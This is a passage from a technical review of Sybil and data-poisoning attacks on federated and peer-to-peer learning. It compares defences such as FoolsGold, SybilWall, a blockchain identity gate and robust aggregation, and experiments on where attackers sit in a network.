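The defence did worst against a single attacker, as expected from the example. In one test with network-traffic data, it also penalised an honest client, treating it as the lone attacker's accomplice. In another test, a single attacker's backdoor failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model no longer recognised 7s well. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, configured for one malicious client. When a lone attacker and five Sybils attacked at the same time, each defence failed on its own, but the two together stopped both attacks.

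FoolsGold also has conditions that a real system may not meet:

- Every class must appear in at least one honest client's data. Otherwise there is no honest influence on that class for the defence to preserve.
- The server must be honest and must see each client's update. This rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, to protect the clients' privacy.
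- Clients must train in synchronised rounds, so that the server can compare their updates.
- The Sybils must resemble each other, and keep doing so.

An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can violate the last condition by making the Sybils less alike. Fung and colleagues tested this attack against a countermeasure that compares only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers, so that Sybils can't disguise themselves with differences that have no effect. The attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters and failed when it compared fewer than a tenth of them, but comparing only about a hundredth made honest clients look like Sybils too.

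They also found a disguise that gets past this countermeasure if the attacker has enough identities to make up for its weakening of each Sybil. In one configuration, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest client with data on the targeted class, compared with slightly more than one on an undefended server. This requirement is a real obstacle only if identities cost something.

Later experiments suggest that FoolsGold may not keep improving as the number of Sybils grows. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attackers who don't coordinate, finds that on MNIST the defence does poorly against few malicious clients and better against more, as Fung and colleagues would expect, but gets worse again when the malicious share is high.

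### Ten hospitals and up to fifteen Sybils

The most direct comparison of FoolsGold with robust rules uses medical data. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital. They divided 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, among ten simulated hospitals. Each hospital had between about 8,700 and about 105,600 admissions, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

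Sybils joined in round 10 of 50. Two, five, ten or fifteen of them made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants. Each claimed to have as much data as an average hospital. The experiments covered three kinds of attack:

- All Sybils sent the same random update.
- The Sybils sent random updates that differed from each other, with an expected similarity of 0.5 instead of 1.
- The Sybils trained normally on real patient records with reversed labels, so that survivors counted as deaths and deaths as survivors.

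None of these attacks targeted a specific victim or used a trigger, so Tertulino and colleagues measured the damage to the model as a whole. Only 2.16% of admissions ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be about 98% accurate. They therefore used the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. Without an attack, federated training reached 0.869 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.876 for training on the pooled records.

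| Defence | Same random update | Differing random updates | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | Held against a minority | Held against a minority | Held against a minority, failed at 50% |
| Limit on the size of each update | Held against a minority | Held against a minority | Failed |
| FoolsGold | Held up to 60% | Failed at 33% | Held at 50%, the highest share tested |
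| Identity gate | Held up to 60% | Held up to 60% | Held up to 60% |

The experimenters used the true number of Sybils in the robust rules wherever the formulas allowed it, an advantage the rules wouldn't have in practice. Even so, each rule failed against at least one kind of attack once Sybils made up half of the participants.

FoolsGold failed more dramatically. When the Sybils sent differing updates, it gave them all of the weight and the honest hospitals none. The rescaling step can produce this reversal because it gives full weight to the participant whose history is least similar to any other's. Suppose each hospital's highest similarity to another hospital is 0.9, because they are all learning the same task, while the Sybils' highest similarity is 0.5. The first weights are 0.1 for hospitals and 0.5 for Sybils. Rescaling turns these into 0.2 and 1, and the logit step turns them into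 0 and 1.

An earlier experiment suggests the same mechanism. In *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), which describes backdoor attacks on models that classify graphs, FoolsGold failed to detect malicious clients whose updates were unlike each other. With a single attacker, the model also got worse at its ordinary task. The paper's hypothesis is that FoolsGold gave the attacker more weight than the honest clients.

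Tertulino and colleagues' own proposal is to check who is sending an update rather than what it contains. Their identity gate works as follows:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a medical licensing board, checks a hospital's documents and approves its account. In one version, the hospital gets a signed digital credential with an expiry date.
2. A program on a blockchain keeps the list of approved accounts.
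3. In each round, a hospital trains the model and submits a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that would change if the update did. The program accepts hashes only from approved accounts.
4. The server averages only the updates that match an accepted hash.

During training, the Sybils tried 385 times to approve themselves and submitted 15,785 hashes, but none of these attempts succeeded. The model performed as though there had been no attack. This follows from the design, because an excluded Sybil has no influence, whatever it sends and however many others there are. The experiment therefore tests whether the software enforces the rule. The rule's usefulness depends on the issuer, because a careless or corrupt issuer that approves fictitious hospitals would allow the Sybils to take part again.

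The gate also doesn't stop a real hospital from poisoning its own updates. When the largest hospital reversed its labels, the mean AUC over three runs fell from 0.872 to 0.746. In one run, the AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. Using the median after the gate solved this, because the gate keeps Sybils from becoming the majority and the median can then handle a malicious minority. The combination kept an AUC of 0.893 at every Sybil share and with one or two malicious hospitals.

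Checking hashes added about 1% to training time on a local test network. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assumed, ten hospitals would pay about $28 per round on Ethereum's main network, or $2,800 for 100 rounds. On a network that bundles transactions, a round would cost about 14 cents. They acknowledge that if all the hospitals trusted whoever runs the server, ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils just as well for almost nothing. The blockchain's advantage is that every member can check whom the issuer approved and which updates the program accepted.

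These results are limited because the ten "hospitals" are parts of one hospital system's records, each condition had only three to five runs, and no attack was targeted. FoolsGold's success against reversed labels is encouraging, but the experiments did not test it against backdoors.

### Likeness and deviation as evidence

FoolsGold and the robust rules treat similar updates in opposite ways. Two Sybils that send identical updates improve each other's Krum scores, whereas FoolsGold gives both a weight of zero.

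| | FoolsGold | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| What counts against a participant | Being too similar to another | Being too far from the rest |
| Effect of adding identical Sybils | Gives the attack away | Makes the attack look normal |
| A lone attacker with an extreme update | Keeps full weight | Loses influence |
| Honest participants most at risk | Those with nearly the same data as another | Those with unusual data |

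When data is non-IID, with each client holding one digit, honest updates are very different, which helps FoolsGold and hurts Multi-Krum. When honest clients have similar data, robust rules become more reliable, but FoolsGold has more difficulty separating those clients from Sybils. For example, FoolsGold might treat hospital branches with similar patients as Sybils, while a robust rule might treat a specialist clinic as an attacker.

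Combining a robust rule with FoolsGold narrows the attacker's options, as the test with a lone attacker and five Sybils showed. But the combination doesn't stop an attacker with a majority of identities that all send different updates, because robust rules need an honest majority and FoolsGold looks for Sybils that send similar updates. Both defences judge participants by their updates, which the attacker controls. To stop this attack, the system has to limit the number of identities, as the gate does.

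### What changes when there is no server

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "federated learning" to mean training with a central server unless otherwise stated. Much of the literature does the same, so claims that a defence works in federated learning usually rest on experiments with a server.

Those experiments leave out everything that depends on a client's position in the network. In the ten-client experiment, the two-to-one ratio on the 1s applied to every client because they all received the same model. A result such as "held up to 33%" likewise describes the whole system, but in a peer-to-peer network the malicious share differs between neighbourhoods.

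Comparing updates is also harder in a peer-to-peer network. Clients of a central server all start each round from the same model, so differences between their updates come from that round's training. Peer-to-peer nodes start from different models, and two honest neighbours may differ because they have been averaging with different parts of the network. A node that keeps a history for each neighbour also has to start again whenever its neighbours change.

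Although the identity gate in the hospital experiment uses a blockchain, a single server does all the averaging, so the experiment does not test peer-to-peer training. Tertulino and colleagues designed the blockchain to keep the approvals and accepted hashes on many machines, but in the training experiments it ran on one.

Without a central server, FoolsGold mainly loses its complete view of the updates. In Werthenbach and Pouwelse's standard network, thirteen Sybils can give each of 99 honest nodes exactly one malicious neighbour. A server would receive thirteen nearly identical updates among 112 and could assign all thirteen a weight of zero. Each honest node, however, receives only one Sybil's update and has no second one to compare it with, which is the case FoolsGold handles worst. SybilWall, Werthenbach and Pouwelse's adaptation of FoolsGold to peer-to-peer networks, has to make up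 for this missing information.

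## Experiments with many Sybils in a peer-to-peer network

SybilWall is the first defence designed for Sybil poisoning in a network without a server. Werthenbach and Pouwelse developed it for a 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It keeps FoolsGold's assumption that Sybils resemble each other more than honest participants do, and adds a way for each node to receive information about Sybils elsewhere in the network.

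### What the attacker can do

The attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to any honest nodes it chooses. Werthenbach and Pouwelse limit it through assumptions about the network and the attacker's resources:

- No node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, which is eight in the experiments.
- Every honest node has at least one honest neighbour. This excludes eclipse attacks, in which malicious nodes take over all of a node's links.
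- Each node sends the same model to all its neighbours and signs its messages, so nobody can impersonate it.
- The attacker has only enough computing power for one training run. All its Sybils share the result, so their models are very similar.

An open network can't easily guarantee every node an honest neighbour. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest an invite-only network, but also argue that invitations slow adoption and that joining should be effortless. They point to methods for enforcing the cap on neighbours that use network delays or random walks to find nodes with too many links. But the cap applies to each identity, so an attacker whose Sybil reaches it can add another.

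Gaucher and colleagues' general limit relies on malicious nodes reporting one value to one honest group and a different value to another. An attacker with free identities could do this even though each node must send everyone the same model, by using separate Sybils for the two groups. Only the assumption of a single training run prevents it here.

### Attack edge density

An attacker facing 99 honest nodes needs 99φ attack edges, rounded up, for an attack edge density of φ. Each Sybil can supply at most eight of these edges.

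| φ | Attack edges | Fewest Sybils | Malicious neighbours per honest node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 198 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 396 | 50 | 4 |

The attacker spreads its edges evenly, so that the number of malicious neighbours differs by at most one between any two honest nodes. If φ isn't a whole number, some nodes get an extra attack edge. The attacker wants these extra edges far apart, to make detection harder, but with every honest node close to one. Finding the best positions is computationally hard, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse approximate them with K-medoids, a clustering method that picks a central node to represent each group.

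They distinguish three ranges of φ by how much an honest node can find out from its own neighbours:

- **Dense** (φ ≥ 2): every honest node has at least two Sybil neighbours and can compare them with each other.
- **Distributed** (ε < φ < 2): at least some honest nodes have no more than one Sybil neighbour, so they have no second one for comparison.
- **Sparse** (φ ≤ ε): attack edges are few and far apart, and most honest nodes have no Sybil neighbour.

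They don't give a value for ε, so the line between sparse and distributed attacks is loose.

In theory, robust aggregation should already be unreliable at φ = 4. If honest nodes also keep to the cap of eight neighbours, a node with four Sybil neighbours has at most four honest ones. Counting its own model, it then has at most five honest models and four malicious ones. Krum formally requires at least eleven models to tolerate four attackers, so no node meets its condition. The median has an honest majority only at nodes with four honest neighbours, and at nodes with two, the Sybils are in the majority.

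### How SybilWall finds Sybils

In each round, a node using SybilWall does the following.

1. It trains its model and adds the result to the sum of all the models it has produced so far. This sum is its model history:

$$h_i^T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} w_i^t$$

   Here $w_i^t$ is node *i*'s model after local training in round *t*. The node signs the history together with the round number.

2. It sends each neighbour its own history and one other node's signed history. The neighbour subtracts the sender's previous history from the new one to recover the latest model, so the node doesn't have to send that model separately.
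3. It chooses the other node's history at random, with a weight of $\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$, where *d* is the number of links the history has travelled. With λ = 0.8, the value in the experiments, each extra link multiplies the weight by about 0.45. The node never sends a neighbour that neighbour's own history or one that it received from that neighbour.
4. It stores the histories it receives and keeps the most recent one for each node.
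5. It scores its neighbours with FoolsGold's similarity calculation, using the stored histories of distant nodes as well. It leaves its own history out of the comparison.
6. It averages its neighbours' models according to their scores and gives its own model the maximum weight. Distant nodes' histories serve only for comparison, and their models don't enter the average.

Suppose an honest node A has one malicious neighbour, the Sybil X, and A's honest neighbour B is connected to another Sybil, Y. With FoolsGold alone, A could compare X only with honest nodes, and X would keep its weight. With SybilWall, B will eventually send A the history of Y. A then finds that X and Y are nearly identical and stops using X's model. If B has seven neighbours besides A and knows no other histories, it has a 1/7 chance of picking Y's each round, so there is a 79% chance that A receives it within ten rounds.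 This chance falls as B learns about more nodes, but A's other neighbours also send histories.

An attacker could slow this down by linking the same Sybil to A and to all of A's honest neighbours. At φ = 1, A has at most seven honest neighbours, so a single Sybil has just enough links to do this. Any other Sybil's history would then have to pass through at least two honest nodes to reach A. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe where their attacker places its edges, but not how it groups them into Sybils, so their experiments may not include this tactic.

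The signatures prevent the attacker from altering other nodes' histories in transit, for instance to make two honest nodes look like Sybils, but a Sybil can still sign a misleading history of its own.

SybilWall, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe as having "boundless scalability", needs more computation at each node as the node stores more histories. FoolsGold on a server compares every pair of participants, so 112 participants require 6,216 comparisons. A SybilWall node with eight neighbours has only 28 pairs to compare among them, but it also stores histories from further away. If it eventually knew all 111 other nodes, it would have to store 111 histories, each as large as a model, and compare 6,105 pairs, almost as many as the server. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest discarding old histories to save resources, but a node that does this loses evidence about distant Sybils. Every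 message also carries two histories, so SybilWall needs about twice the traffic of plain gossip averaging.

### Whole models instead of updates

FoolsGold runs on a server and compares updates. Fung and colleagues used only the part of each update for the model's final layer. SybilWall compares sums of whole models because a peer-to-peer node doesn't know the averaged model from which each neighbour started training, so it can't calculate the neighbour's update.

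Sybils are harder to distinguish when FoolsGold compares whole models, because honest models also have a lot in common. Suppose each honest history consists of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. Any two honest histories then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, although their individual parts have a similarity of 0. Identical Sybils have a similarity of 1 and still get a weight of zero. But if slight differences lower their similarity to 0.995, FoolsGold's formula gives each of them about half the weight of an honest node. Sybils could create such differences by each adding its own random noise, with 7% of the length of its history.

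Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that a sum of models is a poor record of a node's behaviour and would prefer a sum of updates. But a node would then have to trust its neighbours to report which models they started training from. A Sybil could train a poisoned model *m*, invent a random starting model *r*, and claim that its update was *m* − *r*. If each Sybil invented a different *r*, their updates would look unrelated even though they all sent the same poisoned model. This doesn't work when a central server runs the training, because the server provided the starting model.

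A node could verify a neighbour's claimed starting point by repeating the training, but it would need the neighbour's private data. Alternatively, all nodes could agree on one averaged model before each round. Werthenbach and Pouwelse reject the existing method for this because it requires all of them to behave honestly while the nodes reach agreement.

### Results by data set and density

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall on four image datasets, each with ten classes. The nodes trained a single-layer network on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They trained LeNet-5, a small multi-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. The results are curves plotted over training, and most of the findings concern which defence or setting did better rather than exact scores.

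Label flipping was generally more successful on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than on the two simpler data sets. Werthenbach and Pouwelse attribute this to the larger model. A distant Sybil's history may be several rounds old when it reaches a node, so the node compares it with a more recent history from its own Sybil neighbour. Even if both Sybils always send the same model, their summed histories differ, and they can differ in more ways when the model has more parameters. This suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable, but a comparison of two model types can't separate the effect of size from that of the harder images.

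Experiments on FashionMNIST compared SybilWall with plain averaging, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. At φ = 1, several rules resisted label flipping, and SybilWall had the highest accuracy under that attack. It slowed the backdoor attack but didn't stop it, and the attack's success rose throughout training. Backdoor scores under SybilWall followed the same trend on all four data sets.

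At φ = 4, most rules failed against both attacks, while FoolsGold and SybilWall seemed unaffected. Every honest node had four near-identical Sybil neighbours, which FoolsGold can handle without gossip. SybilWall's additions therefore contribute little in dense attacks. They should help more at lower densities, where FoolsGold without a server depended heavily on the network's topology and SybilWall's results were better and more consistent.

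Werthenbach and Pouwelse were surprised that, under the backdoor attack, Krum and Multi-Krum had higher clean accuracy at φ = 4 than at φ = 1. If Krum was selecting Sybil models, those models must have classified clean images fairly well. That is hard to reconcile with the backdoor formula, which, taken literally, means that Sybils never train on clean images.

SybilWall was the only rule consistently among the best, though it didn't beat every other rule in every test. In the experiments with different data distributions, all on CIFAR-10, its accuracy improved and label flipping became less successful as the data became more evenly distributed.

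Bouchiha and colleagues provide a partial comparison of other defences. In their default network, three of 20 nodes are malicious and each node has ten neighbours, so an honest node has about 1.6 malicious neighbours on average. With a server, Multi-Krum and two other defences kept backdoor success at roughly 16% to 21%. Without a server, both defences adapted from server-based training and rules designed for peer-to-peer training failed against backdoors at this proportion of malicious nodes, especially on uneven data. The benchmark doesn't include FoolsGold or SybilWall, so it can't show whether similarity detection would have done better against the same attacks.

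### Lone attackers and the accuracy cost of stopping them

Gossip doesn't help against an attacker with only one identity, who keeps as much weight as an honest neighbour. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge this and say SybilWall would have to be combined with another defence to stop a lone attacker.

They tried three combinations on SVHN, at φ = 1:

| Version | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
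| SybilWall alone | Highest | Highest |
| Krum filter: sets one model's weight to zero based on its Krum score | Substantially lower than SybilWall alone, but the highest of the three combinations | Similar to SybilWall alone |
| Median of the better-scoring half of the models | Close to the weighted median | Lower than SybilWall alone, but well above the weighted median |
| Median weighted by SybilWall's scores | Lowest | Considerably lower than the others |

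All three additions made the network more resistant to Sybils but reduced its accuracy. When data is this uneven, a median, like the trimmed mean, may discard the only model that has learned a particular class. Werthenbach and Pouwelse consider the median of the better-scoring half the most promising addition. They think it depends on the application whether the added resistance is worth the lost accuracy.

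They describe the Krum filter as removing the model with the *lowest* Krum score, which is puzzling. A low score means that a model is close to its nearest neighbours, so this would remove a typical model instead of an outlier. Fung and colleagues had suggested using Multi-Krum to remove the outlier. The description may be a mistake. If it isn't, the filter could still work against similar Sybils, whose models also tend to have low scores, but it would be a poor defence against a lone attacker who sends an extreme model.

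These tests used 13 or more Sybils, so they don't measure how well the additions work against a single attacker. Werthenbach and Pouwelse's other defence against backdoors, stopping training early, wouldn't work for a network that trains continuously on new data.

### Sybils or attack edges?

Werthenbach and Pouwelse claim that additional Sybils make an attack less successful under SybilWall. They varied the density φ from 0.1 to 2 on MNIST. Accuracy hardly changed, but both attacks were more successful at low densities. Label flipping also became less successful over time, as nodes collected more histories. Werthenbach and Pouwelse conclude that SybilWall removes an attacker's reason to create many Sybils.

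However, raising φ changes several things at once. Between φ = 0.1 and φ = 2, the minimum number of Sybils rises from 2 to 25, and the number of attack edges rises from 10 to 198. The share of honest nodes with a malicious neighbour rises from about 10% to 100%. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes weakens the attack.

A better test would keep the 99 attack edges of φ = 1 and divide them among either 13 or 99 Sybils. Every honest node would still have one malicious neighbour, so only the number of identities would change. With more identities, nodes could find more matching histories through gossip, which should help SybilWall. A second test would instead keep 25 Sybils and vary their number of links.

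A defence also has to withstand the Sybil density that works best for the attacker. In these experiments that was the lowest density, which takes as few as two Sybils. The claim that many Sybils are counterproductive may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the network is safe, because an attacker who knows about SybilWall can use fewer.

The result also raises doubts about how SybilWall deals with sparse attacks. Its gossip favours information about nearby nodes, on the assumption that poison from distant Sybils fades as honest nodes train and average. At φ = 0.1, about nine tenths of the honest nodes had no malicious neighbour, yet the average attack success over all honest nodes was higher than when every node had one. Distance therefore protected nodes less at this density than similarity detection did at higher densities.

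Werthenbach and Pouwelse ran this experiment only on MNIST, with the simpler model. On larger models, where gossiped histories are harder to match, extra Sybils might be less of a disadvantage to the attacker.

### Sybils that differ from each other

SybilWall assumes that an attacker with many identities can carry out only one training run. That would be a very weak attacker in these experiments, because the single-layer model for MNIST has 7,850 parameters and an ordinary computer can train dozens of such models at once. The assumption is more realistic for large models, which take much more computing power to train. Werthenbach and Pouwelse mention click farms, which have many devices, as an example of attackers without this limit.

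If each Sybil trained separately, it would start from the average of the models around it. Sybils in different parts of the network would then send different models, even though they had the same poisoned data. Werthenbach and Pouwelse expect that this would make the Sybils' histories highly diverse. Comparing updates would reveal the Sybils' common aim better, but Sybils could invent the starting points used to calculate those updates.

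An attacker can also disguise its Sybils without further training by adding noise to unimportant parameters. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest Fung and colleagues' countermeasure, which compares only the important parameters, and list several ways to identify them. They leave the countermeasure to future work, so their experiments do not show how much noise SybilWall can tolerate.

The hospital experiments give some idea of how much noise FoolsGold tolerates on a server. Tertulino and colleagues had ten Sybils send the same random update, each with its own added noise. FoolsGold kept an AUC of 0.893 when the noise was 10% or 30% as strong as the shared part, which should correspond to similarities of about 0.99 and 0.92 between the Sybils' updates. It failed when the noise was as strong as the shared part, which should give a similarity of about 0.5. With five such Sybils, FoolsGold failed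 gradually. The Sybils had about a third of the total weight when they joined in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

SybilWall probably tolerates less noise, because honest models are more alike than honest updates are. But the hospital attack was untargeted, whereas an attacker using Sybils to plant a backdoor has to add noise without destroying the backdoor.

Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie (2025) object to similarity defences for the same reason in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*. In their later test, SybilWall did not effectively counter poisoning.

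### Networks in which neighbours change

In Werthenbach and Pouwelse's experiments, no node, honest or Sybil, joins or leaves during training. SybilWall can handle a node that goes offline for a while. When the node returns, it skips one extra round to collect two consecutive histories from each neighbour. A network whose membership and links keep changing is a harder case, because SybilWall improves as histories accumulate, and these would be out of date more often.

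When nodes change neighbours, the attacker can also gain a larger share of links than its share of nodes. Many peer-to-peer systems use peer sampling, in which nodes regularly exchange lists of participants and choose new neighbours from them. Malicious nodes can fill these lists with each other's names. The BRAHMS protocol was designed to limit such attacks. According to *AUPE* (2026), a paper on a more resistant method, malicious nodes that make up 24% of a network can still take up 71% of the entries in honest nodes' lists under BRAHMS.

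If a node drew eight neighbours independently from such a list, five or six would be malicious on average. SybilWall could detect them easily if they were alike. But there would also be a 6% chance that all eight were malicious, which would violate the assumption that every node has an honest neighbour. In a network of 99 honest nodes, this would affect about six at any one time, and the affected nodes would change as their neighbours did.

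In simulations with 10,000 nodes, 26% of them malicious, *AUPE*'s own method brought the malicious share of the lists close to 26%. This removes the attacker's disproportionate advantage, but an attacker with unlimited identities can still raise the malicious share of the network by adding more nodes.

### Coalitions around a single node

A defence that looks for outliers has the opposite weakness to SybilWall's, because it deteriorates when malicious neighbours cooperate. In *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, Bouhaddi and Adi (2025) measured how quickly this happens and tried to repair the defence.

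In their system, a node takes the coordinate-wise median of its neighbours' models as a reference and measures each neighbour's distance $d_j$ from it. The neighbour's trust score for the round is

$$s_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_j}{\sqrt{\text{Var} + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

where Var is the variance of the distances and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neighbour close to the reference gets a score near one. Its reputation is a running average, with 70% from the previous reputation and 30% from the new score, and it determines the neighbour's mixing weight.

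The following example shows how cooperation can reverse the scores. The target has five neighbours, and ε is small enough to ignore.

| Malicious neighbours | Distances: honest, malicious | Trust scores: honest, malicious |
|---|---|---|
| One, sending an extreme model | 1, 6 | 0.61, 0.05 |
| Three, all sending the same model | 1, 0 | 0.13, 1 |

When three of the five neighbours send the same model, the median is that model, so the malicious neighbours get perfect scores and the honest ones look like outliers.

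To recognise such coalitions, Bouhaddi and Adi add an alarm that goes off when three conditions hold at once: the variance is very low, more than 60% of the neighbours have a high reputation, and the node's loss on its own data is still high. The idea is that trustworthy neighbours who agree should have helped the node to learn. After an alarm, the node gives its own model a weight of 95% for ten rounds. If its loss has fallen by then, it gradually increases the weight of its neighbours' models again.

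The experiments used a network of 50 nodes with an average degree of four. Each node had 1,200 MNIST images, unevenly distributed by class, and trained a two-layer neural network for 200 rounds. They followed one target node and recorded how many of its malicious neighbours it detected.

| Target's neighbours | Reputation alone | With alarm and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One is malicious | Above 65% | Above 90% |
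| 40% are malicious and cooperate | 42% | Above 90% |
| All are malicious and cooperate | 18% | Above 90% |

The full defence also stayed above 90% when attackers came and went during training. In all four situations, it gave the target the lowest loss of the methods tested.

The fall from 65% to 18% fits the theory of robust aggregation. The attack in these experiments didn't need many malicious nodes, because with about four neighbours per node, 40% is roughly two attackers.

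The full defence's high detection rates are harder to interpret, because Bouhaddi and Adi don't report how often it flagged honest neighbours. The alarm applies to the whole neighbourhood. Flagging every neighbour gives a perfect detection rate if all of them are malicious, but with a 40% coalition it would also flag the honest majority. It isn't obvious why a 40% coalition would trigger the alarm at all, since the honest neighbours have uneven data and their models should keep the variance from becoming very low.

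Recovery also only partly isolates a node from its neighbours. If a surrounded node didn't train, its neighbours' models could still make up as much as 40% of its model after ten rounds at 5% per round. The node's local training has to counteract this influence, which is easier if its own data contradicts the poison.

The condition about loss is the weak point against targeted attacks. A backdoor doesn't noticeably raise a node's loss on clean data, and neither does a label flip between classes that the node has no examples of. In both cases the alarm wouldn't go off, and only the reputation scores would protect the node.

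## Experiments on network shape and attacker position

Werthenbach and Pouwelse's attacker spreads its links evenly over the honest nodes. In many networks, though, a few nodes have far more links than the rest, and several studies measure how much an attacker gains by controlling them. Nearly all of these studies turn existing nodes malicious instead of adding new ones, so their attackers already hold positions that a Sybil would first have to obtain.

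### An early lead for central attackers

Syros and colleagues ran a network of 60 nodes for up to 200 rounds. Each node had 5,200 images of handwritten digits, evenly divided among the ten classes. The three malicious nodes (5%) put a trigger on half of their images and multiplied their updates by ten before sending them.

The experimenters picked the three nodes either at random or with one of four rankings:

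- degree;
- PageRank, which favours nodes with well-connected neighbours;
- effective network size, which favours bridges between separate groups;
- clustering coefficient, which is high if a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

In a small-world network, placing malicious nodes by any of the first three rankings roughly doubled attack success compared with random placement when clean accuracy was 90% or 93%. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked very well wherever the malicious nodes were, so position matters much less if the operator trains to convergence than if training stops at 93%.

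The attacker didn't need to know the whole network. Syros and colleagues limited its view to a fifth of the nodes, all within three links of a random starting point. Final attack success was 98%, compared with 99% for an attacker who could see every node. Before convergence, the full view worked better when the examples were divided evenly among nodes, but when they were divided unevenly, the division affected success more than the view did. Success rose as the number of malicious nodes increased from one to six. Networks of 80 and 100 nodes learned slightly more slowly but were still vulnerable.

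This was a strong attack, however. If a node has twelve neighbours, one of them malicious, and all the updates are otherwise the same size, amplification raises the malicious update's share of the total from 1/13 (8%) to 10/22 (45%). An attacker with that much influence can succeed from a poor position, given time.

### Hubs or just more links?

Syros and colleagues found that the scale-free network was the most vulnerable of their three topologies, and attributed this to its hubs. But its greater number of links could also explain the result, since its mean degree was 19.2, compared with 12 and 5.5 for the other two. The scale-free network also learned slowly, which gave the attacker more rounds before measurement.

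Their CIFAR-10 test, with 30 nodes, complicates both explanations, because the backdoor took hold sooner in the random and scale-free networks than in the small-world one. If these smaller networks ranked by density in the same order as the larger ones, the small-world network was the middle one, and the backdoor took hold sooner in both the sparsest and the densest.

Gabrielli and Tolomei largely removed the problem by comparing six topologies of similar density, averaging about four to five links per node. Each network had 50 nodes, five of them malicious, and trained on evenly distributed MNIST digits for 30 rounds. The backdoor attackers didn't amplify their updates. The next table gives the average backdoor success over honest nodes, with five runs per condition. For the last column, a search algorithm chose the attackers' positions to maximise Byzantine Placement Influence, the exposure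 score from the theory of gossip averaging.

| Topology | Random positions | Highest degree | Spread apart | Highest influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully connected groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| The same groups with more links between them | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Five communities with some well-connected members | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
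| Dense core of ten nodes, sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Geometric (links between nearby nodes) | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 49.5% |

(The last column shows the better of two search algorithms, which usually gave similar results.)

Good positions tripled the success of the same attack on the scale-free graph. They added only six percentage points on the ring of groups, because the nodes there are nearly interchangeable. The scale-free and core–periphery networks were the safest of the six against randomly placed attackers, but were among the three most affected by well-placed ones. A topology's vulnerability therefore depends on how the attacker got its positions.

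The averaging weights help to explain why random attackers do so badly in a network with hubs. Suppose a malicious node has two links, both to hubs with 19 links. Under the symmetric weights that Gabrielli and Tolomei use, each hub gives it a weight of 1/20, for a total of 1/10, and the other 9/10 stays with the node itself. A malicious hub whose 19 neighbours all have fewer links also gets 1/20 from each, for a total of 19/20, so in the first round it exposes the honest nodes to nine and a half times as much poison. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so randomly chosen attackers usually do too.

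Pan and Tang also found that randomly placed attackers were less effective on scale-free networks, in experiments with 20 nodes. With plain averaging and 30% of the nodes malicious, a backdoor in a text classifier succeeded 59% of the time on a scale-free network and 75% of the time on a random network in which every node had the same degree. For traffic signs, the rates were 60% and 73%. Pan and Tang attribute the difference to shorter distances between nodes in the regular network, but having attackers at the edge of the scale-free network would have the same effect.

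Position mattered less in Gabrielli and Tolomei's untargeted attack. On the scale-free graph, the loss of accuracy rose from 14.1 percentage points with random positions to 20.5 with the best ones. The disturbances were so large that even a small fraction of one could do damage far from the attacker.

### Spreading attackers apart

Piaseczny and colleagues tested whether attackers are more effective when they are far apart. Their networks had 25 nodes, five of them malicious, and classified pictures of clothing. The malicious nodes altered their own training images in the direction that most increased the model's error. The study compared placing attackers at random, at the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality, at widely separated nodes, and by a hybrid method that starts with separated nodes and sometimes moves an attacker to a more central neighbour.

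The most effective attacker positions depended on the network's topology. In geometric networks with even data, accuracy at the honest nodes fell to 20.6% with separated attackers, 19.9% with the hybrid strategy and 21.4% with random positions, but only to 34.3% with attackers at the most central nodes. Central nodes in these networks tend to be close together, in the densest area. In random networks, where most nodes have similar positions, all four strategies did about equally well. In networks grown like scale-free ones, central attackers did best, reducing accuracy to 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid and 21.1% for random positions.

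These final differences are mostly small, and the attackers' positions had a clearer effect on how fast the damage occurred. In the geometric networks, the separated and hybrid attacks reached their full effect around round 60, while the others hadn't by round 100. Piaseczny and colleagues therefore also add up the accuracy lost over all rounds from the start of the attack. They report that, by this measure, the hybrid beat the next-best strategy by as much as 678.6%, in a network with two attackers. The ratio is presumably that large more because the runner-up achieved so little than because the hybrid was strong.

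The table of six topologies shows a similar pattern. Spreading the attackers apart worked well on the two networks built from groups but much less well on the three with strong hubs or cores, where choosing their positions by degree did better. Testing a defence against only one of these strategies would underestimate the threat to some networks.

### Links carry poison and dilute it

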